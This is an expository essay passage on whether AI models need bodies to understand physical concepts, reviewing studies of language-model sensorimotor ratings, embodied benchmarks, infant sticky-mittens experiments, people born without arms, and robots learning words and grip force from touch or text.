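GPT-4 fell furthest below human agreement on hearing, while the other three models did so on taste. A microphone can detect sound without a body, so hearing should not be the hardest sense for a model that lacks only a body. GPT-4 had learned from text and images but not from sound, so missing data is the simpler explanation. For actions, Xu and colleagues leave open both missing data and the lack of a body. People may describe their movements too rarely for models to learn about them from text, or concepts of movement may depend more on bodily experience than concepts such as colour do.

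### Adding images, then adding ratings

GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the qualities that people's ratings link most closely to sight. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini, which had also learned from images, with text-only PaLM. GPT-4's touch ratings improved too, although it had never touched anything. This makes sense because people can often touch what they can see, and a photograph of wet glass shows something about how slippery it is.

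The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't published. A later result casts more doubt on the explanation. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o-mini, which also accepts images, and found that its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They asked about each word separately and told the model to reply with only a number, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models lists of words with the instructions that human raters received. Either the model or the way of asking could have produced the difference, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

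Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. For touch, the correlation between its ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Training on Dutch ratings improved its ratings of English words, and training only on sensory ratings improved its action ratings.

The model's extra training included no ratings of the test words, so whatever it used to rate a new word, such as how much people touch the thing it names, must have come from its original training on text and images. The extra training probably taught it how raters use the scale, so it could express what it had already learned. The ratings came from people with bodies, as does the "pre-grounded" text that Floridi and colleagues describe, but the model didn't need a body of its own.

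However, a version trained on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved at rating words. Wu and colleagues conclude that what a model learns in one format transfers poorly to another. The amount of training may also have mattered, because that version had 800 training examples and the version trained on English ratings had 25,938.

None of the 11 Lancaster ratings directly concerns weight, effort or fragility. A model can learn that people experience *glass* through touch and with their hands without learning how hard they can squeeze a glass without breaking it. These studies also included no model trained with a body. To test the concept claim, researchers would have to give the same questions to a vision-language model and to the robot controller built from it.

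### Knowing when asked

Rating tasks specify the quality the model should consider, but in everyday life people often have to notice for themselves that effort or pain matters. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) came closer to testing this by repeating two psychology experiments on 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

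In the first experiment, each model was given 293 abstract nouns, such as *justice*, and listed four properties or situations associated with each one. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, internal states and emotion, social life, and verbal association. For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each category and correlated these shares with those from human participants. This time they used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

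No model averaged above 0.37 across the categories, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would score about 0.97 against each other. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings and internal states less. They mentioned senses and movement about as often as people did, but in response to different nouns.

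People in this experiment responded to German nouns, while the models saw English translations, which could have lowered the models' scores. But the second experiment, with 236 abstract words, different participants and different categories, gave a similar result. The best models reached about 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people. A language model sorted the answers, but this doesn't explain the gap either, because sorting the answers of three leading models by hand barely changed their scores.

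The same 21 models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including touch, movement and emotion. The best model reached 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models generally scored higher. So the models had much of the relevant information but didn't bring it up the way people do.

The researchers looked for this information inside two small Google models, the 4-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. At each step, a model's internal state is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active "features" from many possible ones, and researchers can often tell what a feature responds to. For this study, the researchers collected sentences with the last word removed and recorded which features were active just before the model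 would produce a particular noun. They then checked whether the activity of those features followed people's ratings of other nouns.

For most of the qualities, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Some features followed the human ratings more closely than the ratings the model gave when asked. But some also responded to unrelated words.

A model can have such a feature and hardly use it, because many features together determine each next word, and the influence of each depends on the rest of the network and the text so far. When a model is asked to rate how strongly *justice* relates to emotion, a feature that tracks emotion helps it produce the right number. When it is asked to list whatever comes to mind, words that often appear near *justice* in text, such as *law* and *court*, can have a stronger influence. Chatbots are also trained to give tidy, informative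 answers, which may favour definitions over feelings.

Steering the model gave some support to this explanation. Chlapanis and colleagues repeated the first experiment on the smaller Gemma model while holding one feature at a high value. A feature linked to internal states raised the share of answers about them by 9.4%, and one linked to social life raised the share of social answers by 14.7%. The features can therefore affect what the model writes, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses them as people do. The researchers treat steering only as a check on their labels.

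They doubt that larger models or better text-based training will close the gap. They may be right, but they didn't test a model with a body, so their results don't show whether a body would close it. The low scores for listing properties were also for abstract words, so we can only extrapolate from them to words like *heavy* or *fragile*.

If the pattern does hold for physical situations, a model that plans a robot's actions might answer correctly when asked whether a high reach will hurt the woman with the sore shoulder, yet never check for this when she asks for water. The robot's designers could make the planner ask about pain before every handover, but that would help only with the needs they had thought of.

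### Physical common sense

A more direct test is to ask models what will work. *PIQA*, which Yonatan Bisk and colleagues published in 2020, pairs everyday goals with two possible methods, only one of which is right. One goal is to separate an egg yolk from the white using a water bottle. The right method is to squeeze the bottle, hold it against the yolk and stop squeezing, so that suction lifts the yolk; the wrong one is to keep pushing. People got about 95% of the questions right, and the best model at the time got 77%. GPT-3, which had learned from text alone, passed 80% later that year.

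Scores like these show that text contains a good deal of practical physics. But the test includes the right answer among the options, and a model may have read similar advice on a how-to website. Choosing an answer also requires much less precision than squeezing the bottle.

Models did worse when they had to carry out tasks in simulated surroundings. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) lists several such tests. On EmbodiedEval, which includes navigation and handling objects, GPT-4o succeeded on 25% of tasks and people on 97%. On EmbodiedBench, GPT-4o averaged 28.9%, the best score of any model, and models were much better at high-level planning than at detailed control. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so these scores are out of date, but the difference between planning and control is still useful to know.

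A third test, ECBench, consists of questions about video from a robot's or person's viewpoint. GPT-4o got about 50% right, while people got 95%. Models designed for embodied tasks scored 21 to 35%, so specialising in such tasks was not enough by itself to overcome GPT-4o's shortcomings.

### Moving dots and moving bodies

Since the 1970s, psychologists have used point-light displays, which show a moving figure only as dots at its joints, to study how people recognise actions. The displays omit objects and surroundings, such as a glass or a kitchen, that could help identify the action. People still readily recognise walking or dancing, and can often tell what someone intends. One explanation is that they match the dots to movements they know from their own bodies, so advocates of embodiment are interested in how well models without bodies can interpret the displays.

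In their paper proposing internal embodiment, Kadambi and colleagues describe showing models a single point-light image. Gemini 2.0 mistook the figure for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, but failed when the researchers rotated the image by 20 degrees. These examples are too few to show how often the models fail.

The ActPLD benchmark has 158 displays of one person and 70 of two people interacting. The models chose from three labels for the action or the intention, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On the displays of one person, the two human participants scored about 93%, while the models' multiple-choice scores ranged from 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on actions to 46% for a Qwen model on intentions.

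The paper says that all the models beat chance, but its tables include scores below the chance rate of one third. With 158 displays, a model that guesses will usually score between about 26% and 41%, and most of the scores fall in that range. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on the displays of two people, scoring 48% on intentions.

The models received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each recording. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, which may not be enough to distinguish sitting down from bending over. The scores therefore reflect both the models' failure to understand movement and how little movement they were shown.

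A body may not be necessary for recognising actions from a few moving dots. *Flow Snapshot Neurons in Action (2024)* argues that deep neural networks, which work on video and have no bodies, can generalise to such displays. Its dataset reduces videos of ten actions, such as throwing and sitting down, to as few as five dots.

For more recent models, the closest evidence comes from ordinary video. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on 1,632 multiple-choice questions about the movements of a person wearing a camera. The wearer's body is often partly out of view, so the questions are hard for people too. Five people averaged 68.5%. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 50.0%, and the best proprietary model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 47.0%. Guessing would give about 25%.

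The gap between people and the best model varied widely between tasks. People were 45 percentage points better at counting repeated movements and 25 points better at working out how the two hands were cooperating, but the best model was 10 points better at predicting what the wearer would do next. Predicting someone's next action is close to inferring their intention, and a model could do it from knowledge of how activities usually go.

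Counting depends more on seeing every movement. The models normally received 16 frames from clips that averaged 36 seconds, or about one frame every two seconds, and anyone would struggle to count the strokes of a sponge from that. But giving the models as many as 64 frames raised average accuracy by half a point at most, so they were also making poor use of the frames they had.

The researchers' choice of questions probably makes the models look worse. They had four models answer without the video, then removed the 45.9% of questions that at least two got right. Independent guessing would have eliminated about 26%, so the models' knowledge from text evidently helped somewhat. Removing these questions made sense for a test of vision, but it took away much of what models could work out from general knowledge and left what they found hard. The researchers applied no similar filter for people.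 The gap between models and people may be smaller on everyday questions about movement.

Tashkovska and colleagues also trained a model on video paired with three-dimensional records of the wearer's movements, and it improved modestly. The training data came from human bodies, but the model itself never moved anything. If more such recordings closed the gap, that would count against the idea that a model must act to understand action, but a modest improvement doesn't settle the question.

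### From the right answer to the right movement

Even a model that does well on all these tests may act badly. In an exploratory test, *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) had GPT-5.1 steer a robot to a plush penguin and touch it. When the penguin was in view from the start, the model reliably recognised it and generally moved closer. But it drove forward with the penguin off to one side, turned a little and drove forward again, approaching in a spiral, whereas a person would normally turn to face the penguin and then drive straight. GPT-5.1 could probably have given someone sensible directions for walking up to a toy, but it didn't steer the robot that way.

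Engineers can narrow this gap by having a model estimate a property such as fragility and a separate controller set the robot's grip. How well the robot moves then depends on the controller and its sensors as well as the model's estimate.

Human ratings are also averages. A model that matched the Lancaster ratings perfectly would predict how strongly people in general associate *glass* with their hands, but not how high this woman can lift her right arm today. The robot would have to ask her or detect that she slows down halfway through a reach, and current models still have difficulty following a movement as it unfolds.

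## Infants and people with unusual bodies

Comparing people with each other avoids many of the differences that complicate comparing people with models. A baby who can't yet pick anything up and a man born without arms both have human brains and live among other people, but they have much less experience of using hands than most people. If they can still understand what someone reaching for a glass is doing, then a person can understand reaching without having done it. If they can't, the reason may be their lack of practice.

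### Covert imitation

The influential theory of motor simulation holds that we understand an action by mentally rehearsing it ourselves. When you see a hand close around a glass, according to the theory, your brain prepares the same movement without carrying it out. You understand what the other person is doing because you know what you would be doing if you moved that way. The theory therefore predicts that infants and people with unusual bodies will struggle to understand actions they cannot perform.

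The theory owes much of its popularity to mirror neurons, brain cells first found in macaque monkeys that become active both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes the strongest version of the theory, which comes from Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues. In that version, these cells translate what the watcher sees into the watcher's own motor commands, and only this translation gives an immediate understanding of the action.

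If people could recognise an action only by simulating it in their own motor system, a machine without arms would have a serious problem. But the motor system could also become active after the watcher has recognised the action, and so contribute nothing to recognising it. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, therefore separate the claim that simulation is strictly necessary from the weaker claim that it helps people who can do it. Brain scans of typical adults can't settle either claim. Researchers need to study people who have never made the movement, or enable someone to make a movement they couldn't make before.

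### Velcro mittens

Infants usually start reaching for and grasping things at four to six months. At about five months, they start to treat other people's reaches as aimed at objects. The timing suggests that they learn this by reaching for things themselves, but they could also learn it by watching people, which a five-month-old has done for two months longer than a three-month-old.

In 2002, the psychologist Amy Needham and her colleagues found a way to give infants early experience of picking up objects. They covered the palms of small mittens with Velcro and put matching Velcro on some toys. A three-month-old can't grasp a toy but can bat at it, and the toy then sticks to the mitten and moves with the hand.

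In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions*, Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) used these "sticky mittens" with 30 three-month-olds. Each infant spent three minutes with a teddy bear and a ball bare-handed, then 200 seconds with the mittens on. After a toy had been stuck to a mitten for several seconds, the experimenter put it back on the table so the infant could try again. Half the infants did this before a test of how they perceived another person's reach, and half did it afterwards.

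The test relied on infants' tendency to look less at an event as it repeats and longer when it seems to change. Each infant watched a hand in a mitten reach repeatedly for the same one of two toys, a bear or a ball, until the infant's looking time had fallen by half. The researchers then swapped the toys' positions. On some trials the hand reached to a new place for the same toy, and on others it reached to the old place for the other toy. An infant who had noticed only how the hand moved should look longer at the reach to the new place, while one who thought the person wanted the original toy should look longer when she grasped the other one.

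Of the 15 infants who had practised first, 11 looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, compared with only 4 of the 15 who hadn't yet practised. Among those who had practised, the effect was stronger in infants who had spent more time looking at a toy while touching it with a mitten (a correlation of 0.57). The effect wasn't reliably related to time spent just looking at the toys.

However, an infant who swats a toy also sees a mitten make the toy move, and might learn the same thing by watching someone else. *Learning from their own actions* (Gerson and Woodward, 2014) tested this with 60 infants. Each infant who practised was paired with one who watched an experimenter's mittened hand move the toys, much as Held and Hein had paired each walking kitten with one that rode along. The infants who watched saw about 66 seconds of this on average, compared with 50 seconds of looking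 and touching for their partners. In the test, the infants who had practised looked about 5.5 seconds longer when the hand changed its goal. Those who had watched showed no reliable preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

Few human experiments come closer to isolating the effect of acting, but the two groups' experiences weren't perfectly matched. The infants who watched saw fewer separate contacts with the toys, and they saw the movement in one stretch instead of spread over three minutes. Gerson and Woodward found no sign that the number of contacts affected the results, but they say that spreading the experience out may have contributed to the difference between the groups. Because Velcro held the toys, the infants who practiced never felt their fingers close on anything, so they can't have learned what a grasp feels like. But they did experience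 the toy moving when they moved, which the infants who watched could not.

The infants may have learned something about the particular toys they practised with, not about reaching in general. Gerson and Woodward had another 30 infants practise with a block and a smiley face, then tested them with the ball and the bear. These infants showed no preference for the changed goal. But their results didn't differ significantly from those of the infants who had practised with the ball and bear, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the learning carried over weakly or not at all.

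*The sticky mittens paradigm* (van den Berg and Gredebäck, 2020), a review of 17 studies, reports a similar finding about cause and effect. Practice with the mittens helped infants of four and a half months notice that one ball had set another moving, but this didn't extend to new situations. *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) argues that such narrow learning is a problem for the idea that infants get their concept of a goal from their own actions, because someone who had acquired the concept should be able to apply it to a different toy.

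Older infants seem to get more from acting. Gerson and Woodward describe an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which 15-month-olds learned that an action, such as pushing a button, made a toy do something. Infants who had only watched could apply this to new toys, but those who had performed the action themselves did so more robustly. This modestly supports something like the generalisation claim in humans. In a study of 80 nine-month-olds, *Infant action understanding*, Chung, Filippi and Woodward (2024) also found that practice with a tool improved infants' understanding of other people's actions, especially among those who had been less skilled at using one object to get another.

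### Effort, danger and need

A person handing someone a glass needs to know both what the other person is reaching for and how hard the reach is for them. Infants show signs of understanding this difficulty surprisingly early.

In 2013 Amy Skerry and colleagues showed three-month-olds a person reaching over an obstacle to get an object. They then took the obstacle away, and the person either reached straight for the object or repeated the high arc, which was now a waste of effort. Infants who had practised with sticky mittens looked longer at the wasteful reach, but those who had worn mittens that didn't stick, or had no training, did not.

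According to Van den Berg and Gredebäck, Skerry's team concluded that practice helped the infants see what a person was reaching for. On this account, infants already expect people to take efficient routes, but can't apply this expectation until they know the goal, because a route is only a detour relative to a destination. It is hard to see how the practice could have taught them that detours are wasteful, since they had only batted at toys on a table and had never reached over an obstacle.

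Liu, Brooks and Spelke then ran five experiments with 152 infants who couldn't yet reach and had no practice with mittens. When a person picked up an object, the infants showed no strong preference between direct and roundabout reaches. When the person's touch visibly changed the object, they looked longer at the roundabout reaches. A visible result probably makes the goal easier to spot, which is what Skerry's team thought practice did. A combined analysis with Skerry's experiments found a larger effect in infants who had practised. So practice seems to strengthen infants' sensitivity to roundabout reaches, but they can have it without practice.

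The view that infants learn about other people's goals from their own also faces a difficulty in principle. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, asks how infants would come to understand their own goals if moving gives them only light, sound and the sensation of movement. An infant who feels her arm swing and sees a bear move still has to work out that she was trying to get the bear.

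By ten months, infants can judge how much someone wants something from how hard they will work for it. *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which an animated character made a small effort but refused a medium one to reach one goal, and made a medium effort but refused a large one to reach another. When the character could later reach both goals equally easily, infants looked longer if it went to the one it had worked less hard for. Psychologists model this as inferring how much a person values a goal from the effort they accept to reach it. The effort came from a high barrier, a steep ramp or a wide gap in different experiments, so the infants were probably not responding to a single visual feature such as path length.

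The 2022 experiments tested danger, which is harder to see. The character made physically identical jumps over trenches of different depths and never fell. Thirteen-month-olds looked longer when it later chose the goal for which it had risked the shallower fall. To do this, they had to imagine what would have happened if a jump had failed. Ten-month-olds did not succeed consistently. The researchers had expected walking and falling to help infants develop this ability, and the age difference fits this. But infants change in many other ways between 10 and 13 months, and the researchers did not compare walkers with non-walkers of the same age.

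*Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (Woo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the case of the woman with the sore shoulder. In one experiment, 16-month-olds watched two characters struggle to push boulders uphill, one on a steep hill and the other on a gentle one. A different helper aided each character. When an experimenter held out pictures of the two helpers, 15 of 20 toddlers reached for the one that had helped on the steep hill. In another experiment, the two tasks were the same, but the toddlers had earlier seen that one character was weaker. They looked more at the helper that had chosen the weaker character. They had taken account of how hard the task was for that character, using what they had learned about its strength by watching it.

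Younger children may find it hard to see helping this way. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* (2025) reports that infants did not distinguish a helper that made another character's task easier from one whose similar movements did not. Even with the toddlers, we can't say what their own bodies contributed, because by 16 months they had pushed, climbed and got tired, and the researchers didn't vary that experience.

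### Two weeks of practice and no better reaching

If motor simulation explains the mittens result, the practice should have given infants a movement to simulate. It should then also make them better at reaching, at least with continued practice. Van den Berg and Gredebäck found that the evidence for this was weak. Some studies reported more reaching after two weeks of training, one found a benefit only two months later, and others found none. In one of the positive studies, the training group was already reaching about twice as much as the comparison group before training started.

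van den Berg, Libertus and colleagues (2022), in *A Pre-registered sticky mittens study*, ran a more careful test with 96 three-month-olds in Uppsala, Sweden. They published their predictions and planned analyses before collecting any data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They assigned the infants at random to daily practice with sticky mittens, daily sessions in which a parent moved the toys, or no training. Parents in the first two groups put in about an hour and a half altogether over two weeks. Sensors on the infants' thumbs and fingers then recorded how they reached.

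The mittens did not improve reaching, which increased in all the groups as the infants got two weeks older. In the sensor task, infants who had practised went from 83 recorded reaches before training to 124 afterwards, while those with no training went from 84 to 133.

This undermines the usual explanation of the mittens result. If an hour and a half of practice doesn't measurably improve an infant's reaching, it seems unlikely that 200 seconds gives her a motor skill she can use to interpret someone else's reach. She may instead have learned to pay attention to what hands do to toys, or to expect something to happen when a hand touches a toy. Either would help her recognize the goal of a reach without covertly imitating it.

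But the Swedish result doesn't refute the effect on perception. The researchers also tested how the infants saw other people's actions, but kept those results for a later paper. An infant might also learn what reaching is for before she gets any better at it, just as a first tennis lesson can teach someone what good players are trying to do without improving their serve.

Van den Berg and Gredebäck call the effects on perception robust and count six independent studies that found them. Five is a fairer count, because the infants in one of the six, by Liu, Brooks and Spelke, never wore the mittens. One of the five recorded electrical activity from the scalps of four-month-olds. After practice, the infants' brains responded more strongly to a hand reaching towards an object than to one reaching away, a pattern usually seen at about six months. The results are encouraging, but several studies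 were small, and the reviewers themselves ask for preregistered ones.

### People born without arms

Adults born without arms provide a better test than infants of whether understanding an action requires having performed it. Infants can't tell researchers what they see, and even those who can't yet grasp objects have been waving their arms since birth.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza compared eight people born without arms with 27 typical adults of similar ages. In one test, participants watched videos of an actress miming familiar actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The researchers revealed each video gradually and measured how much of it people needed to see before they recognised the action. The two groups did equally well.

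The other test used point-light displays, the moving dots that many AI models fail to interpret. Some showed arm actions, such as playing the violin, and others showed leg actions, such as moonwalking. Relative to the comparison group, the people born without arms were less accurate with arm actions than with leg actions. Only three of the first five participants had shown this difference, and the researchers had concluded that vision alone was enough to interpret even the dots. They changed their view after testing three more people, which gave them enough evidence to see an effect across the group.

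Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored visual description of it, and that simulation helps when the match fails. Someone who can covertly copy an odd pattern of movement can keep it in mind for longer while identifying it. This fits an earlier finding that people born without arms are worse at remembering hand postures for even a few seconds. They compare simulation to lip-reading, which is useful in a noisy room but isn't needed to understand speech.

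The participants described as "born without upper limbs" had quite different bodies. One had ordinary working hands just below her shoulders, another had shortened arms with some fingers, and others had no arms or hands. Those with hands may have been able to simulate some of the movements, so their success with the mimed actions is weaker evidence against the theory. But the woman in the original group who had no arms or hands also did as well as the comparison participants.

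The trouble with dots could instead come from a lack of visual experience. People with arms move them and also watch them move all day, from close up. People born without arms lack both kinds of experience, so the study can't separate their effects.

Further evidence counts against the strong theory. Ostarek and Bottini report that people born without hands look ahead to where someone else's hand is going, as other people do. Vannuscorps and Caramazza describe a patient, J.R., whose brain disease gradually damaged the areas that control movement. Over three years he found it increasingly hard to perform actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people.

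### Faces that cannot move

A care robot will often have to judge from someone's face whether a movement hurts. Supporters of motor simulation think people read faces by covertly copying them, so people who have never been able to move their faces should find this difficult.

In *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) tested 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that causes facial paralysis from birth. They used five demanding tests, including one in which people had to tell genuine smiles from fake ones. Two of the 11 scored in the normal range on all five. These two also made mistakes similar to those of the 25 people in the comparison group, which suggests that they weren't using an unusual method. Both could move their mouth and eyelids slightly, but these movements covered only a small part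 of what the expressions require.

Two people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can recognise facial expressions without motor simulation, but not to show that simulation makes no difference. The other nine each scored below the normal range on at least one test, but those scores are hard to interpret because Moebius syndrome often affects vision and other abilities too. In an earlier study of six people with the syndrome, five had trouble recognising expressions, but all five also had trouble recognising people from their faces or had other visual problems.

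### What blind people know about seeing

Researchers have also studied blind people, who lack a sense rather than the ability to move. This research is relevant to AI because blind people have to learn about sight largely as a language model does, from what sighted people say.

Ostarek and Bottini describe work by Marina Bedny and colleagues, who asked people to judge how similar verbs were in meaning. The verbs included some for giving off light, such as *sparkle* and *glimmer*, and some for looking, such as *stare*. People blind from birth and sighted people gave very similar answers. Blind people may have learned a good deal about these words from language, but Ostarek and Bottini point out that other senses could have helped. Staring involves concentration and tensed muscles, which a blind person knows from experience.

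Colour is a harder test because no other sense detects it. When researchers asked about the appearance of animals, people blind from birth didn't seem to know the typical colours of many of them. This may be partly because sighted people rarely mention a thing's usual colour and are more likely to mention a surprising one, so what blind people hear can be misleading.

Most of what the robot needs to know about a glass is more like staring than colour, because it has effects that a learner can observe without having the experience itself. People feel an object's weight when they lift it, but others can see them strain and hear the thud when they put it down. A learner without a body can pick up some of this from video.

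### From people to machines

These studies show that people can recognise actions they have never performed and read facial expressions they cannot make. This is encouraging for robotics. Like someone born without arms, a robot would have to learn about bodies unlike its own largely by watching, and people do this well.

These studies don't show that a mind could do without a body altogether, since everyone in them had one, as well as a brain that evolution had shaped for living among others. In *What do infants know about actions they cannot yet perform?*, Shari Liu, who led the experiments on wasteful reaches, told the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines that infants may learn so quickly because they start with a few hypotheses about the physical and psychological world. A model would have to get something equivalent from its training data or its designers.

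The evidence that bodily experience helps is weaker but worth taking seriously. Acting taught infants something that watching didn't, at least over a few minutes. Most VLAs learn by copying recordings, so they are closer to the infants who watched, although the recordings also contain the robot's commands. If the mittens result applies to machines, it favours robots that try things for themselves, but it gives no reason to expect that what they learn with one set of objects will carry over to another.

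Machines may not get the benefit that simulation gives adults. If covert imitation mainly helps people hold a movement in mind, a computer can store the video instead, though current models don't use extra frames very well. Simulation should also help less when the observer's body differs from that of the person observed. For example, a robot with a two-fingered gripper has no movement that corresponds to the way an elderly woman shifts her grip to spare her shoulder.

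## Learning weight, fragility and effort by touch

Even a simple two-fingered gripper can detect when an object starts to slip if it has the right sensors. This matters when a robot picks up an egg, because it has to squeeze hard enough to hold the egg but not so hard that the shell breaks.

Friction between the shell and the fingertips holds the egg up. Each fingertip can support a weight of up to μ times the force with which it presses, where μ (the coefficient of friction) is higher for surfaces that grip each other better. Two fingers can therefore hold an object of mass $m$ if each presses with a force of at least

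$$F = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a 60 g egg and a μ of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 0.6 newtons, or about 1.2 newtons if the shell is wet and μ falls to 0.25. Lifting the egg quickly takes more force, because the fingers have to accelerate it as well as support it. The grip force must also stay below the force that cracks the shell.

A model can learn the typical mass of an egg from text. Text is less useful for friction, which depends on the particular shell and fingertips and on whether either is wet. A robot that knows the mass can estimate friction by gradually loosening its grip until the egg begins to slip. If that happens at 1.2 newtons, the coefficient of friction must be about 0.25, and the robot can tighten its grip again. Touch is less helpful for finding the force that cracks the shell. Unlike a peach, which gives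 a little before it bruises, an eggshell hardly gives at all before it breaks, so the robot has to rely on text or on its experience with other eggs.

### Learning words by handling objects

Researchers were connecting words to touch by 2004, when Deb Roy and his colleagues described *Ripley*, a robot arm that handled objects on a table. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Ripley's designers defined *heavy* and *light* by how easily the arm could lift things. This grounds the words in action but ties their meanings to one arm. An object that Ripley could barely lift might be light for an adult and heavy for a child.

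Later robots learned such words from examples. *Deep Learning for Tactile Understanding From Visual and Haptic Data* (Gao, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) used recordings of a robot squeezing, holding and stroking 53 household objects, ten times each. Its fingertips sensed pressure, vibration and temperature. About a dozen people voted on which of 24 adjectives, such as *soft*, *hard* and *slippery*, applied to each object. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the adjectives and tested them on objects not used in training.

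The researchers scored the networks by AUC, which for *squishy*, for example, is the chance that a network gives a higher score to an object people called squishy than to one they didn't. Guessing gets 50%. Averaged over the adjectives, photographs alone got 77.2%, touch alone 83.2%, and both together 85.9%. Touch was better for *squishy*, *absorbent* and *metallic*, while vision was better for *thin*, *thick* and even *cool*, although the fingertips measured temperature. Touch can help distinguish a metal tin from an equally shiny toothpaste box because metal draws heat from a warm fingertip faster.

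Touch did better even though the vision network had already learned to recognise materials from a large set of photographs, while the touch network had no prior training. However, each adjective had only about five test objects, so the results for single words are uncertain. The robot also followed a fixed routine, and the networks learned from the recordings afterwards, so the experiment compares two senses but doesn't test whether a learner benefits from choosing its own actions.

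In *Learning Multi-Modal Grounded Linguistic Semantics by Playing “I Spy”* (2016), Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues had people teach a robot words by playing a game with it. The robot first used its arm to grasp, lift, hold, lower, drop, push and press 32 cups, bottles, cans and other containers, and recorded the sound, the position of its fingers and the load on its motors. Then 42 people played a version of "I Spy" with the robot. The person described one of four objects on a table for the robot to guess, and then they swapped roles.

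Random guessing takes 2.5 guesses on average. After training on one set of eight objects, the version of the robot that used all its senses needed significantly fewer guesses than this on new objects, but the version that used only its camera never did. When the robot described the objects and people guessed, they needed about 2.5 guesses with either version, so neither had learned words well enough to describe an object usefully.

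Thomason and colleagues also checked how well each version's use of a word agreed with people's. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the objects a word applies to and rarely applies it to others. On average, it rose from 0.20 with vision alone to 0.35 with all the senses. The words with the largest differences, among those with enough examples to compare, were:

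| Word | Change in F1 from adding the other senses to vision |
|---|---|
| *can* | +0.857 |
| *tall* | +0.516 |
| *half-full* | +0.462 |
| *yellow* | +0.312 |
| *pink* | −0.3 |

The researchers explain some of these easily. A tall object pushes back sooner when the arm presses down on it, and a half-full bottle weighs more than an empty one and less than a full one. More surprisingly, the robot relied most on the sound of its finger motors to judge whether an object was *fat*. The motors stop sooner when the fingers close on something wide.

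Touch doesn't reveal colour, and neither version was good at recognising *yellow*. The extra senses made recognition of *pink* worse by adding irrelevant information. The robot's use of *blue* also became correlated with weight (0.55), a coincidence it could pick up because it had so few objects to learn from.

Neither study gives a score for *heavy*, the word a body should help with most. The closest evidence is the robot's use of *water*, which correlated with an object's weight at 0.81, probably because people were describing bottles that had water in them. *Small* correlated with weight at −0.67. In the camera-only version, no word correlated reliably with weight, height or width.

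Much of this advantage would disappear with a current VLM, which can recognise a can or a tall bottle in a photograph. *Half-full* is different because no amount of training lets a camera see through an opaque container. The robot has to lift it, or do something else that reveals what is inside. (Shaking would be another way, but this robot didn't try it.)

### A gentle grip from text

A robot doesn't necessarily need to learn from touch to hold fragile things. *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 a short description of an object, such as "paper cup filled with water", and asked it to estimate the object's mass, friction and stiffness. A program then used the egg calculation to find the total force needed from both fingers, $mg/\mu$. The gripper closed in small steps until its motor current indicated that it had reached this force. The robot sensed contact, but it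 hadn't learned from touching objects before.

The team tried this on 12 objects, from a 0.8 g paper aeroplane to a 900 g bag of rice, with ten attempts at each. A grasp counted as a success only if the robot neither dropped nor damaged the object. Grasps based on GPT-4's estimates succeeded in 80.0% of attempts. Two controllers that tightened the grip when they detected slipping had success rates of 50.8% and 55.0%, and grippers that stopped at a fixed force of 2 or 10 newtons succeeded about 32% of the time. The robot picked up a raspberry undamaged nine times out of ten using GPT-4's estimates, but never with the slip-detecting controllers.

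This is good evidence that text contains much of the information a robot needs to grip gently, but not that text is better than touch, because the slip-reacting controllers inferred slipping from motor current, a much cruder signal than that of the dedicated sensors those methods were designed for. Even so, the controller that started at 0.5 newtons matched or slightly outperformed GPT-4's estimates on an empty paper cup, dried tofu skin and a taco shell. All the methods struggled with the rice. The researchers calculated that it needed 26 newtons, but the gripper could produce only 16.

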